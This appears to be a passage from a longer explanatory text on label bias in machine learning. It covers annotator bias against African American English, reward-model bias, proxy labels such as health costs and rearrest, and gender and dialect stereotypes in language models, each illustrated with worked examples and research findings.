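Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Annotators were more likely to have called a tweet offensive or abusive when this estimate was higher, with correlations of 0.42 in the smaller collection and 0.35 in the larger. A model trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3 percent of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. The real gap may be wider, because the test relied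 on the annotators' labels to decide which tweets were inoffensive.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar pattern in models trained on five collections of tweets.

These patterns do not prove that annotators were biased. For example, the smaller collection in the study by Sap and colleagues began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have picked up different kinds of tweet in each dialect. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which annotators judged 1,351 tweets. When annotators saw only the text, they rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5 percent of the time. The rate fell to 33.1 percent when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were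 the same, so the original judgments depended partly on what annotators knew or had in mind. However, some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment does not establish which answers were right.

Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) includes a case study of Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector from Google's parent company. The detector's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs. A model that learns from such ratings can remove harmless posts by Black users while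 leaving up abuse directed at them.

### When annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, someone has to decide whose answer becomes the label. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Each post received three ratings from members of the group it concerned and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. The posts were machine-generated, so the rates may differ for posts written by people.

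The researchers treated the members' ratings as correct, and existing moderation tools matched those ratings 63.6 percent of the time on average. About 40 percent of the posts in the dataset count as toxic, so a program that called every post harmless would be right about 60 percent of the time. Treating members as the authority on what harms them is reasonable, but it is a moral choice that measurement cannot settle.

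*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that most of them merge several annotators' answers into one label, usually by majority vote. If one annotator in eight belongs to the group a post concerns, and five annotators chosen at random vote on each post, members of that group will be in the majority on fewer than 2 percent of posts. More than half the datasets in the survey give no information about who the annotators were, so users can't check how many belonged to the group.

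Annotators' disagreements follow demographic lines more closely in some datasets than in others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.27 in a dataset of toxicity ratings and 0.24 in one about the safety of chatbot conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators' demographics, especially age, helped to predict the toxicity ratings but were of little help in predicting the safety ratings. Averaging answers mostly removes noise when people differ for personal reasons, but when groups differ, the average depends on which group supplied more annotators, and a model trained on it inherits that imbalance.

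### Preferences that train chatbots

Developers use similar judgments to turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A common formula for the reward model is

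chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Suppose two answers, A and B, have the same content, but A is in standard English and B is in a dialect. If annotators choose A 60 percent of the time, the formula fits best when A's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B's. A reward model that can recognise the dialect will tend to score future answers in it lower by the same amount.

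Such models can easily recognise a dialect. Elle (2026) found in *The Dialect Tax* that a simple classifier could use a language model's internal numbers to tell African American English from standard English with at least 99 percent accuracy, and reward models usually start out as language models. In terms of the admissions formula, the inputs reveal the group almost perfectly, so any bias in the comparisons can easily pass into the scores.

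It is less clear whether today's reward models are biased against African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 test questions and their answers into the dialect, then checked how often 17 reward models picked the answer that the test counted as better. Accuracy fell for all of them, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. On a question asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, for example, one model preferred a refusal when the text was in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in the dialect.

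All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. But when the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Rule-based translation can sound unnatural, which may explain some of the lower scores. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets, and reward models normally score answers to questions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general bias against the dialect.

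Elle's results also suggest there is no uniform penalty. Elle gave ten reward models the same correct answers to problems in the two dialects. For eight of the ten, the scores differed by a statistically significant amount, but the differences were small and changed direction with the task. On average, standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, and African American English scored higher on logic and planning. When the models saw words in isolation, those found only in the African American English texts scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts. Elle trained no models, so the study can't show whether these preferences came from annotators.

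Some of a reward model's preferences come from its base model rather than from the annotators, so a skewed reward model is not by itself evidence that the annotators were biased. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When ranking words as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version placed words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships lower. The gap narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more, and even that was not enough in an exploratory test with Qwen, a third family of models.

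Researchers can isolate the effect of annotators by putting a known bias into the labels, as in the admissions experiment. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Constitutions to Control*, using preference labels biased by gender. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while those that could use only scores on a 329-item rubric passed on much less of it. The researchers derived the rubric from the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave.

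The fitted rubric also rewarded flattery. Because each item had its own weight, the researchers could change the rubric to penalise flattery instead, and models trained on the corrected rewards were much less swayed by users' stated opinions. But language models did the scoring, so a bias in how they apply an item could still enter the reward.

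## Proxy labels: measuring the wrong thing accurately

A model can treat one group worse than another even when it is trained on accurate records, such as hospital bills, rather than opinions, such as admissions scores. This can happen when developers use the bills to stand in for something else, such as how ill the patients are. The bills are then a *proxy label*, and they produce label bias if their relation to the true outcome differs between groups.

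Suppose an insurer spends $2,500 a year per chronic illness on patients in group A but $2,000 on those in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A patient with four illnesses costs $10,000 in group A and $8,000 in group B, so a model that predicts costs perfectly will give the group B patient a lower score. At any given score, patients in group B will have 25 percent more chronic illnesses than those in group A, even though every figure in the data is correct and nobody who recorded the figures was prejudiced.

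### Health costs as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial product. American health systems and insurers used the product to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The product took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

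The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3 percent more active chronic conditions on average than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Earlier medical research implies that the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30 percent difference in death rates.

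The product predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked calibration against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The average Black patient cost 12 percent more than the average White patient but also had 58 percent more chronic conditions, so comparing average costs alone would have hidden the difference.

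Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why care for equally ill people might cost different amounts. Even insured patients, if they are poor, may lack transport or be unable to leave work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors perceive Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Prejudice may therefore have lowered some patients' costs, but the model would have had the same fault if transport were the only cause.

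### How much a different label changes

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which is unavailable when a model makes its predictions. It also passed over White patients below the cut-off who were as sick as the Black patients it moved up. The figure therefore measures how unequal the cut-off was, but it is a poor guide to what a better model would do.

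Using the hospital's data, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
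| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the chosen patients, without any adjustment for race. However, the patients chosen this way accounted for less of the spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money is part of the programme's aim, so a hospital has some grounds for treating cost as the true outcome rather than a proxy. But even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have good reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs, because such programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. That change alone raises the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 percent.

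The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining cost and health, keeping the same features and training process, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

### The response to the study

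Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identifies the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading. The company said its cost model was only one of many factors meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of them.

The hospital's own enrolment figures provide a test of that defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If it had instead picked those with the worst predicted health among these patients, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. Doctors at this hospital had the chance to correct the scores but made little difference.

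FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes a letter in which New York officials told the company to either show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or stop using it. The federal rule *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires the health organisations it covers to look for decision tools whose *inputs* measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The product in the 2019 study would fall under this rule because it used age and sex. A model that predicted costs from past bills alone might not, although its label would be just as skewed.

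Organisations had to comply by May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reports that enforcement plans had become less clear by then, after the health department reorganised and removed some of its guidance. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) writes that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while federal requirements narrow. None of this shows that hospitals have stopped ranking patients by predicted cost.

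### When more information makes predictions worse

A developer who has to use a proxy label can still choose the model's features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, on the grounds that useful information will improve the model's predictions and useless information will do no harm.

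Recall the two people with identical arrest records. The one from the heavily policed district is less likely to reoffend but more likely to be rearrested, as in these invented numbers:

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of arrest after reoffending | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of rearrest | 24% | 15% |

A model of rearrest that includes the district will predict 24 and 15 percent, and so rank the two people in the wrong order. If half of such people live in each district, a model without the district will predict 19.5 percent for both. That underestimates offending, but it doesn't penalise anyone for living near a police patrol.

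The researchers' rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on all the model's other features, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. They prove that leaving it out reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome, provided the model's prediction varies linearly with the feature.

Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping a feature, but they are not necessary. For a yes-or-no feature, and people who are otherwise alike, the researchers' more general formula reduces to

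change in squared error from adding the feature = p × (p − 2t) × V.

Here p is the gap in the proxy between people with and without the feature, t is the gap in the true outcome, and V is the feature's variance, which is 0.25 when half the people have it. In the example, p is 0.09 and t is −0.10, so adding the district increases the error by 0.09 × 0.29 × 0.25, or about 0.0065. Adding a feature reduces the error only when t has the same sign as p and is more than half its size. For the district to meet this condition, its residents would have to be over 4.5 percentage points more likely to reoffend than people with the same record elsewhere.

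As with the biased admissions scores, ordinary testing will not reveal the problem, because the district does improve predictions of rearrest. The usual advice to use more information holds if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the features. Predictions of the proxy then equal predictions of the true outcome plus a constant, so more information improves both.

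Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried their rule on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. Another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if heavily policed, otherwise 0).

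A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of reoffending in a lightly policed area and, if ρ is −0.5, a 31 percent chance in a heavily policed one. The smaller model predicted the simulated offences better whenever ρ was negative, and the larger one did better when ρ was positive enough. The county can't use this exercise to choose between the models, because the answer depends on ρ, which the researchers had to assume. They made their assumption explicit, whereas a developer who includes the area without thinking about it makes one implicitly.

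Their second test used the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, an artificial dataset built to resemble the real records while protecting patients' privacy. It included the true outcome, which was whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the next year. Both models predicted costs, the larger from 150 features covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the smaller from only the 128 about current health. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model identified more of the high-need patients and selected more Black patients. Past spending had helped the larger model predict costs rather than illness.

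Developers should not always withhold demographic information, because it can help a model allow for a distorted feature. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* describes an algorithm that estimated patients' risk partly from their family history of disease, which was less completely reported for Black participants. Without race, the algorithm underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 percent.

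The 2024 result shows that some features do harm, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* points out that it comes with no method for choosing them. The paper's expert-written criteria for admissions are meant to provide one.

### Foster placement as a measure of harm

Child-protection agencies have no reliable record of which children suffer serious abuse or neglect at home. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which supplied the hotline data for the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help its call workers decide which reports to investigate. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years.

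The county knows exactly which children it has placed in care. But placement depends on what officials and courts do, as well as on what happens to the child. Suppose that in each of two groups, 10 percent of the children reported to the hotline are suffering serious harm, and the authorities remove half of these children from their homes. They also remove 2 percent of the unharmed children in the first group and 6 percent in the second, whose families are poorer and more often lack stable housing. The placement rates will be 6.8 percent and 10.4 percent. A model that predicts placement accurately will rate the second group as about one and a half times as risky, even though the same share of children in each group is suffering serious harm.

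The political scientist Virginia Eubanks raised this objection in *Automating Inequality* (2018), arguing that the tool models the community's and the agency's decisions instead of harm to children. She also objected that the county's data describe families who rely on public services in far more detail than families who can pay for help privately.

The tool's designers looked for a measure of harm that did not come from the child-protection system. Rhema Vaithianathan and co-authors reported in JAMA Pediatrics in 2020 that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries. A broken arm does not depend on a caseworker's opinion of the parents, so this finding makes it hard to argue that the scores reflect only poverty. But it does not fully answer Eubanks. A score can track injuries across all children, as predicted costs tracked illness across all patients, and still be too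 high for one group. Checking for this requires comparing the injury rates of children in different groups who have the same score.

Placement has a further weakness that hospital costs mostly lack, because the tool's own score can affect it. The authorities seldom remove a child whose case nobody has investigated. A high score that prompts an investigation therefore raises the chance of the placement it predicted, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

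### Choosing and checking a label

One could object that calling a label a proxy is no criticism, because every label is one. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need, and doctors can diagnose only the patients who come to see them. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was wider than 26.3 percent.

The objection is correct, but some proxies are much worse than others. A proxy is acceptable for comparing groups if people with the same true outcome have the same average label in every group. It may be wrong about individuals, as long as the errors do not favour one group. Costs failed this test because they differed by an average of $1,801 a year between groups with the same true outcome. A proxy is also harder to defend when a more direct measure is available. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) cites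 a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required its staff to be a minimum height and weight. The prison system wanted strong staff and could have tested their strength instead.

The playbook draws on work with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care, and its writers say that a badly chosen label was the most common source of bias they met. Some of their examples:

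| Tool | What its users want to know | What it measures or predicts | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Who needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources a patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Who will choose not to turn up | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to getting there |
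| Forecasts of new disease | Who will fall ill | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurer |
| Grading of knee X-rays | How severe the arthritis is | The damage a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

The playbook recommends looking for a better label by starting from the decision that the prediction will inform. One of its case studies is about an emergency department, where a first assessment is quick and cheap, so missing a critical case does far more harm than a false alarm. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and analysts translated the list into diagnoses and test results available in the records. The existing triage system was much better at catching these cases in White patients than in Black patients.

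To check a proxy label, an analyst sorts people into bands by their score, then plots the average of a better measure in each band, with a separate line for each group. If the lines coincide, equal scores correspond to equal need. For the cost model, the lines coincide when the vertical axis shows spending and separate when it shows illness. Every measure of need has some bias, so the analyst should repeat the check with several that have different weaknesses, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests and blood pressure.

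Software can help compare candidate labels, but people still have to propose them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents a method for this comparison and reports that it could identify the least biased of total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions from only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available.

When a better measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model may be large enough to show which features make the model's predictions worse. Offending is harder to measure, because researchers may be unable to find out reliably who committed a crime, even in a small sample. In that case, developers of risk scores for courts can only check whether they would choose the same features under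 a range of assumptions about unrecorded crime.

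## Stereotypes in text and how language models learn them

Developers of the models described so far had to choose a label, and sometimes chose badly. A language model gets its labels from the text itself, because it trains by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. If writers usually refer to nurses as "she" and engineers as "he", those pronouns are the right answers during training. The model will learn the pattern even if its developers don't hold these stereotypes.

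### How an occupation acquires a gender

Suppose a collection of text has 1,000 sentences in which "he" or "she" comes after the word "nurse", and the pronoun is "she" in 900 of them. For "engineer", it is "she" in 200 out of 1,000. Training penalises the model by −ln(p) for each word, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of p after "nurse" and leaves the rest for "he", its average penalty is

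−0.9 ln(p) − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

An even-handed p of 0.5 costs 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when p is 0.9, the proportion in the text.

The model doesn't store a table of such proportions. It represents each word by an embedding. In a simple model, the score of a possible next word comes from multiplying its embedding by that of the previous word, number by number, and adding up the results. Under the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities,

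ln(chance of "she" / chance of "he") = nurse · (she − he),

where each word on the right stands for its embedding and the dot for this multiplication. To predict well, the model needs the right-hand side to be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for "nurse" and ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, for "engineer". Training therefore adjusts the embeddings until every occupation has a position on a line running from "he" to "she". Today's models compute a list of numbers for the whole preceding passage rather than for one word, but they score the next word in much the same way. Because the association is part of how the model represents the occupation, it can affect tasks that have nothing to do with pronouns.

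Researchers first studied these associations in word embeddings. In *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors showed that embeddings linked men with technical roles and women with nurturing ones, as Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) recount in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*. A year later Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether a set of words, such as job titles, is closer to male or female words. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and co-authors used embeddings to trace gender and ethnic stereotypes through a century of text.

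The biases a language model learns depend on its training text. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on either Wikipedia or Common Crawl, a vast and largely unmoderated copy of the web. As the models got larger, those trained on Wikipedia matched pronouns to jobs more stereotypically, while those trained on Common Crawl completed sentences about groups such as Muslims and gay people more negatively. The texts differed in the same way. Wikipedia had more male pronouns in articles related to occupations, and Common Crawl expressed more negative sentiment about the groups. Wikipedia's editors apparently kept out abuse but did not correct the imbalance in whom the articles were about.

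The models were small, with at most 110 million parameters, but the experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because the models' design and length of training were the same for both texts.

### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo's output

A word's embedding may be a poor predictor of what a model will write, so *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's training text with its output. The study uses OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training text, Dolma, is public, whereas most companies keep theirs secret.

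For each of 220 occupations, researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words, such as "he" and "she", in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent.

Women were scarcer in Dolma than in American labour statistics for most of these jobs. One likely reason is that people write more about men. Fewer than 18 percent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Writers can mention one group more often than another, just as police can detect a larger share of one group's crimes. If women make up 40 percent of a profession but writers mention each man in it twice as often as each woman, women will receive 40 of every 160 mentions, or 25 percent.

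The researchers then had three versions of OLMo write about each job. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". The second version, SFT (supervised fine-tuning), was also trained on examples of good answers to instructions. The third, Instruct, was trained further on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Together, the three versions produced more than 3 million texts.

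Thaler and colleagues compared the corpus with the output by measuring how far each job's split between male and female was from 50:50, then averaging this distance over all the jobs. A job that is 75 percent male or 75 percent female scores 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5.

Dolma scored 0.25 and the base model 0.35, which means the typical split was about 75:25 in the corpus and 85:15 in the base model's output. Jobs that leaned more heavily male in the corpus also tended to do so in the output, whatever the wording of the prompt. The base model therefore learned the pattern in its training text and apparently strengthened it, which would be bias amplification.

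Some of the increase may come from how gendered words were counted. In the corpus, a sentence such as "The plumber fixed her sink" adds a female word for plumbers, even though the plumber may be a man. Such sentences make the measured gender differences between jobs smaller. In the model's output, the researchers kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female. If every text had two gendered words, each with an independent 75 percent chance of being male, 56.25 percent of texts would be all male and 6.25 percent all female, a ratio of nine to one. Discarding the mixed texts would then raise the score from 0.25 to 0.40 without any change in the model. Real texts usually use one gender for each character, so the true effect should be smaller, but still in the same direction as the reported increase.

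SFT scored 0.21. Instruct scored 0.25, the same as Dolma, but its output was skewed in the opposite direction, with women in the majority for most jobs. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between women's share of the output and their share of the corpus.

| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
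| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Construction and extraction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |
| Average | −9 | +11 | +27 |

In architecture and engineering, women's share rose from about 19 percent in the corpus to about 70 percent in Instruct's output. Women also became the majority of scientists. In construction, their share rose only from about 13 percent to about a quarter. The ranking of jobs by women's share stayed roughly the same, but the correlation with the corpus fell from strong to moderate or low.

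The tuning data may explain part of the change. The example answers for SFT contained 61 percent male words and 39 percent female ones, a more even split than in Dolma. In the answer pairs for Instruct, preferred answers had an average male imbalance of 12.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for rejected ones. Training on such pairs pushes a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. This can make the model mention women more often even though both sets of answers lean male, and nothing in the training method ensures that the shift stops at an equal split.

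The prompts may explain another part of the difference. The base model cannot follow instructions reliably, so it received unfinished sentences, while the tuned models were asked to describe a person in the job. Even the same model may produce different characters when it writes a profile than when it completes a sentence.

### What post-training changes in newer models

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the exercise with OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family. They tested the base model and three successive stages of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. At each stage, the model wrote short stories about people in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify their gender. A second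 language model classified the main character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or unstated. In a separate set of stories where the prompt did specify the gender, the classification matched it 90.5 percent of the time.

The researchers report odds, meaning the chance that a character is a woman divided by the chance that the character is a man. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If women were half of the base model's characters in some job, their share would rise to 70, 73 and 76 percent. If they were only 5 percent, their share would be about 14 percent after the third stage.

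Occupation mattered much more than the stage of training. The odds that a carpenter was a woman were 0.006 times those for an artist, and for a mechanic the figure was 0.016. If two-thirds of the artists were women, about 1 percent of the carpenters and 3 percent of the mechanics would be. The odds for a secretary were more than eight times those for an artist.

The statistical model behind these figures multiplies the odds for every job by the same amount at each stage, so it cannot show whether post-training changed the order of the jobs. In the separate rates for each job, the most male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. The increase over the base model is clear, but the further increases from stage to stage are less certain because the estimates have wide margins of error (1.72 to 3.11 for the first stage and 2.14 to 4.62 for the last).

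Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million instructions with answers. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations mostly leaned male. Neither finding can explain why the odds more than doubled. But the researchers determined the workers' gender from the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning normally teaches a model to imitate the answers. Their word count also covered all uses of words such as "king" and "mother", not just those describing invented characters. Women could therefore be common among the characters in the answers without either measure showing it, so the data may still be the cause.

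The first OLMo base model wrote about fewer women than its corpus did, while the OLMo 3 base model, which had not been post-trained, wrote about women at a higher rate than their share of the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations tested. The models were trained on different texts and given different prompts. The OLMo 3 prompt mentioned filling in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which may have encouraged less conventional choices.

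Commercial chatbots show a similar surplus of women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, for the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 jobs. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 jobs, while men did so in only five. In stories by GPT-2 XL, which predates today's post-training methods, 82 percent of the main characters were men. That contrast alone is weak evidence about the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and learned from older text. The OLMo studies are better evidence because they compare stages of the same model.

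These models write about women more often than women appear in the training text. The main pattern they keep from the text is the tendency to present some jobs as more male than others. Counting the characters in such a model's output would therefore suggest that it favours women, but comparing its carpenters with its nurses would show a familiar stereotype.

A language model can write more female characters without making them as varied as its male characters. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more diverse in content than its stories about men. The first stage of post-training increased diversity by 0.99 standard deviations for stories about men but by only 0.27 for stories about women. After the later stages, stories about women were not significantly more diverse than the base model's.

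### Prejudice against a dialect

Post-training can also improve what a model writes about a named group without removing hidden associations. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed this by adapting the "matched guise" experiment from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

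The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They inserted each version into an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability a model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2 percent after the dialect version and 0.1 percent after the standard one, the model would associate it twice as strongly with the dialect. They also tested unpaired tweets in the two dialects, and none of the prompts in either test mentioned race.

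They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early model families linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the five adjectives that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. By the researchers' measure, the models' associations were more negative than those of people in the 1930s. The comparison is not exact, because the early studies asked people openly about a named group, and people's unspoken associations may have been worse than their answers.

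When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much kinder. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the study trained on human feedback, gave only positive adjectives for African Americans, such as "brilliant", but only negative ones for speakers of the dialect. To examine the effect of feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had none. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models were also less prejudiced against African Americans when the prompt named them but more prejudiced against the dialect, although they were better at processing it.

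Hofmann and colleagues think the difference arises because developers filter out openly racist text and train models not to produce it, but leave mocking imitations of Black speech in the data. Common feedback datasets also contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not trace the associations to particular documents.

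The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors adequately explained the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time for the dialect and 62.1 percent for standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for the dialect and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's choice, but they do not predict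 real verdicts or sentences, because no court would decide a case this way.

Newer models still show the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues used the same tweets to test Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They rated the dialect versions less favourably, and the gap was wider when both versions appeared in the same prompt. This is worrying because an employer who uses a model to compare candidates may well put them in the same prompt.

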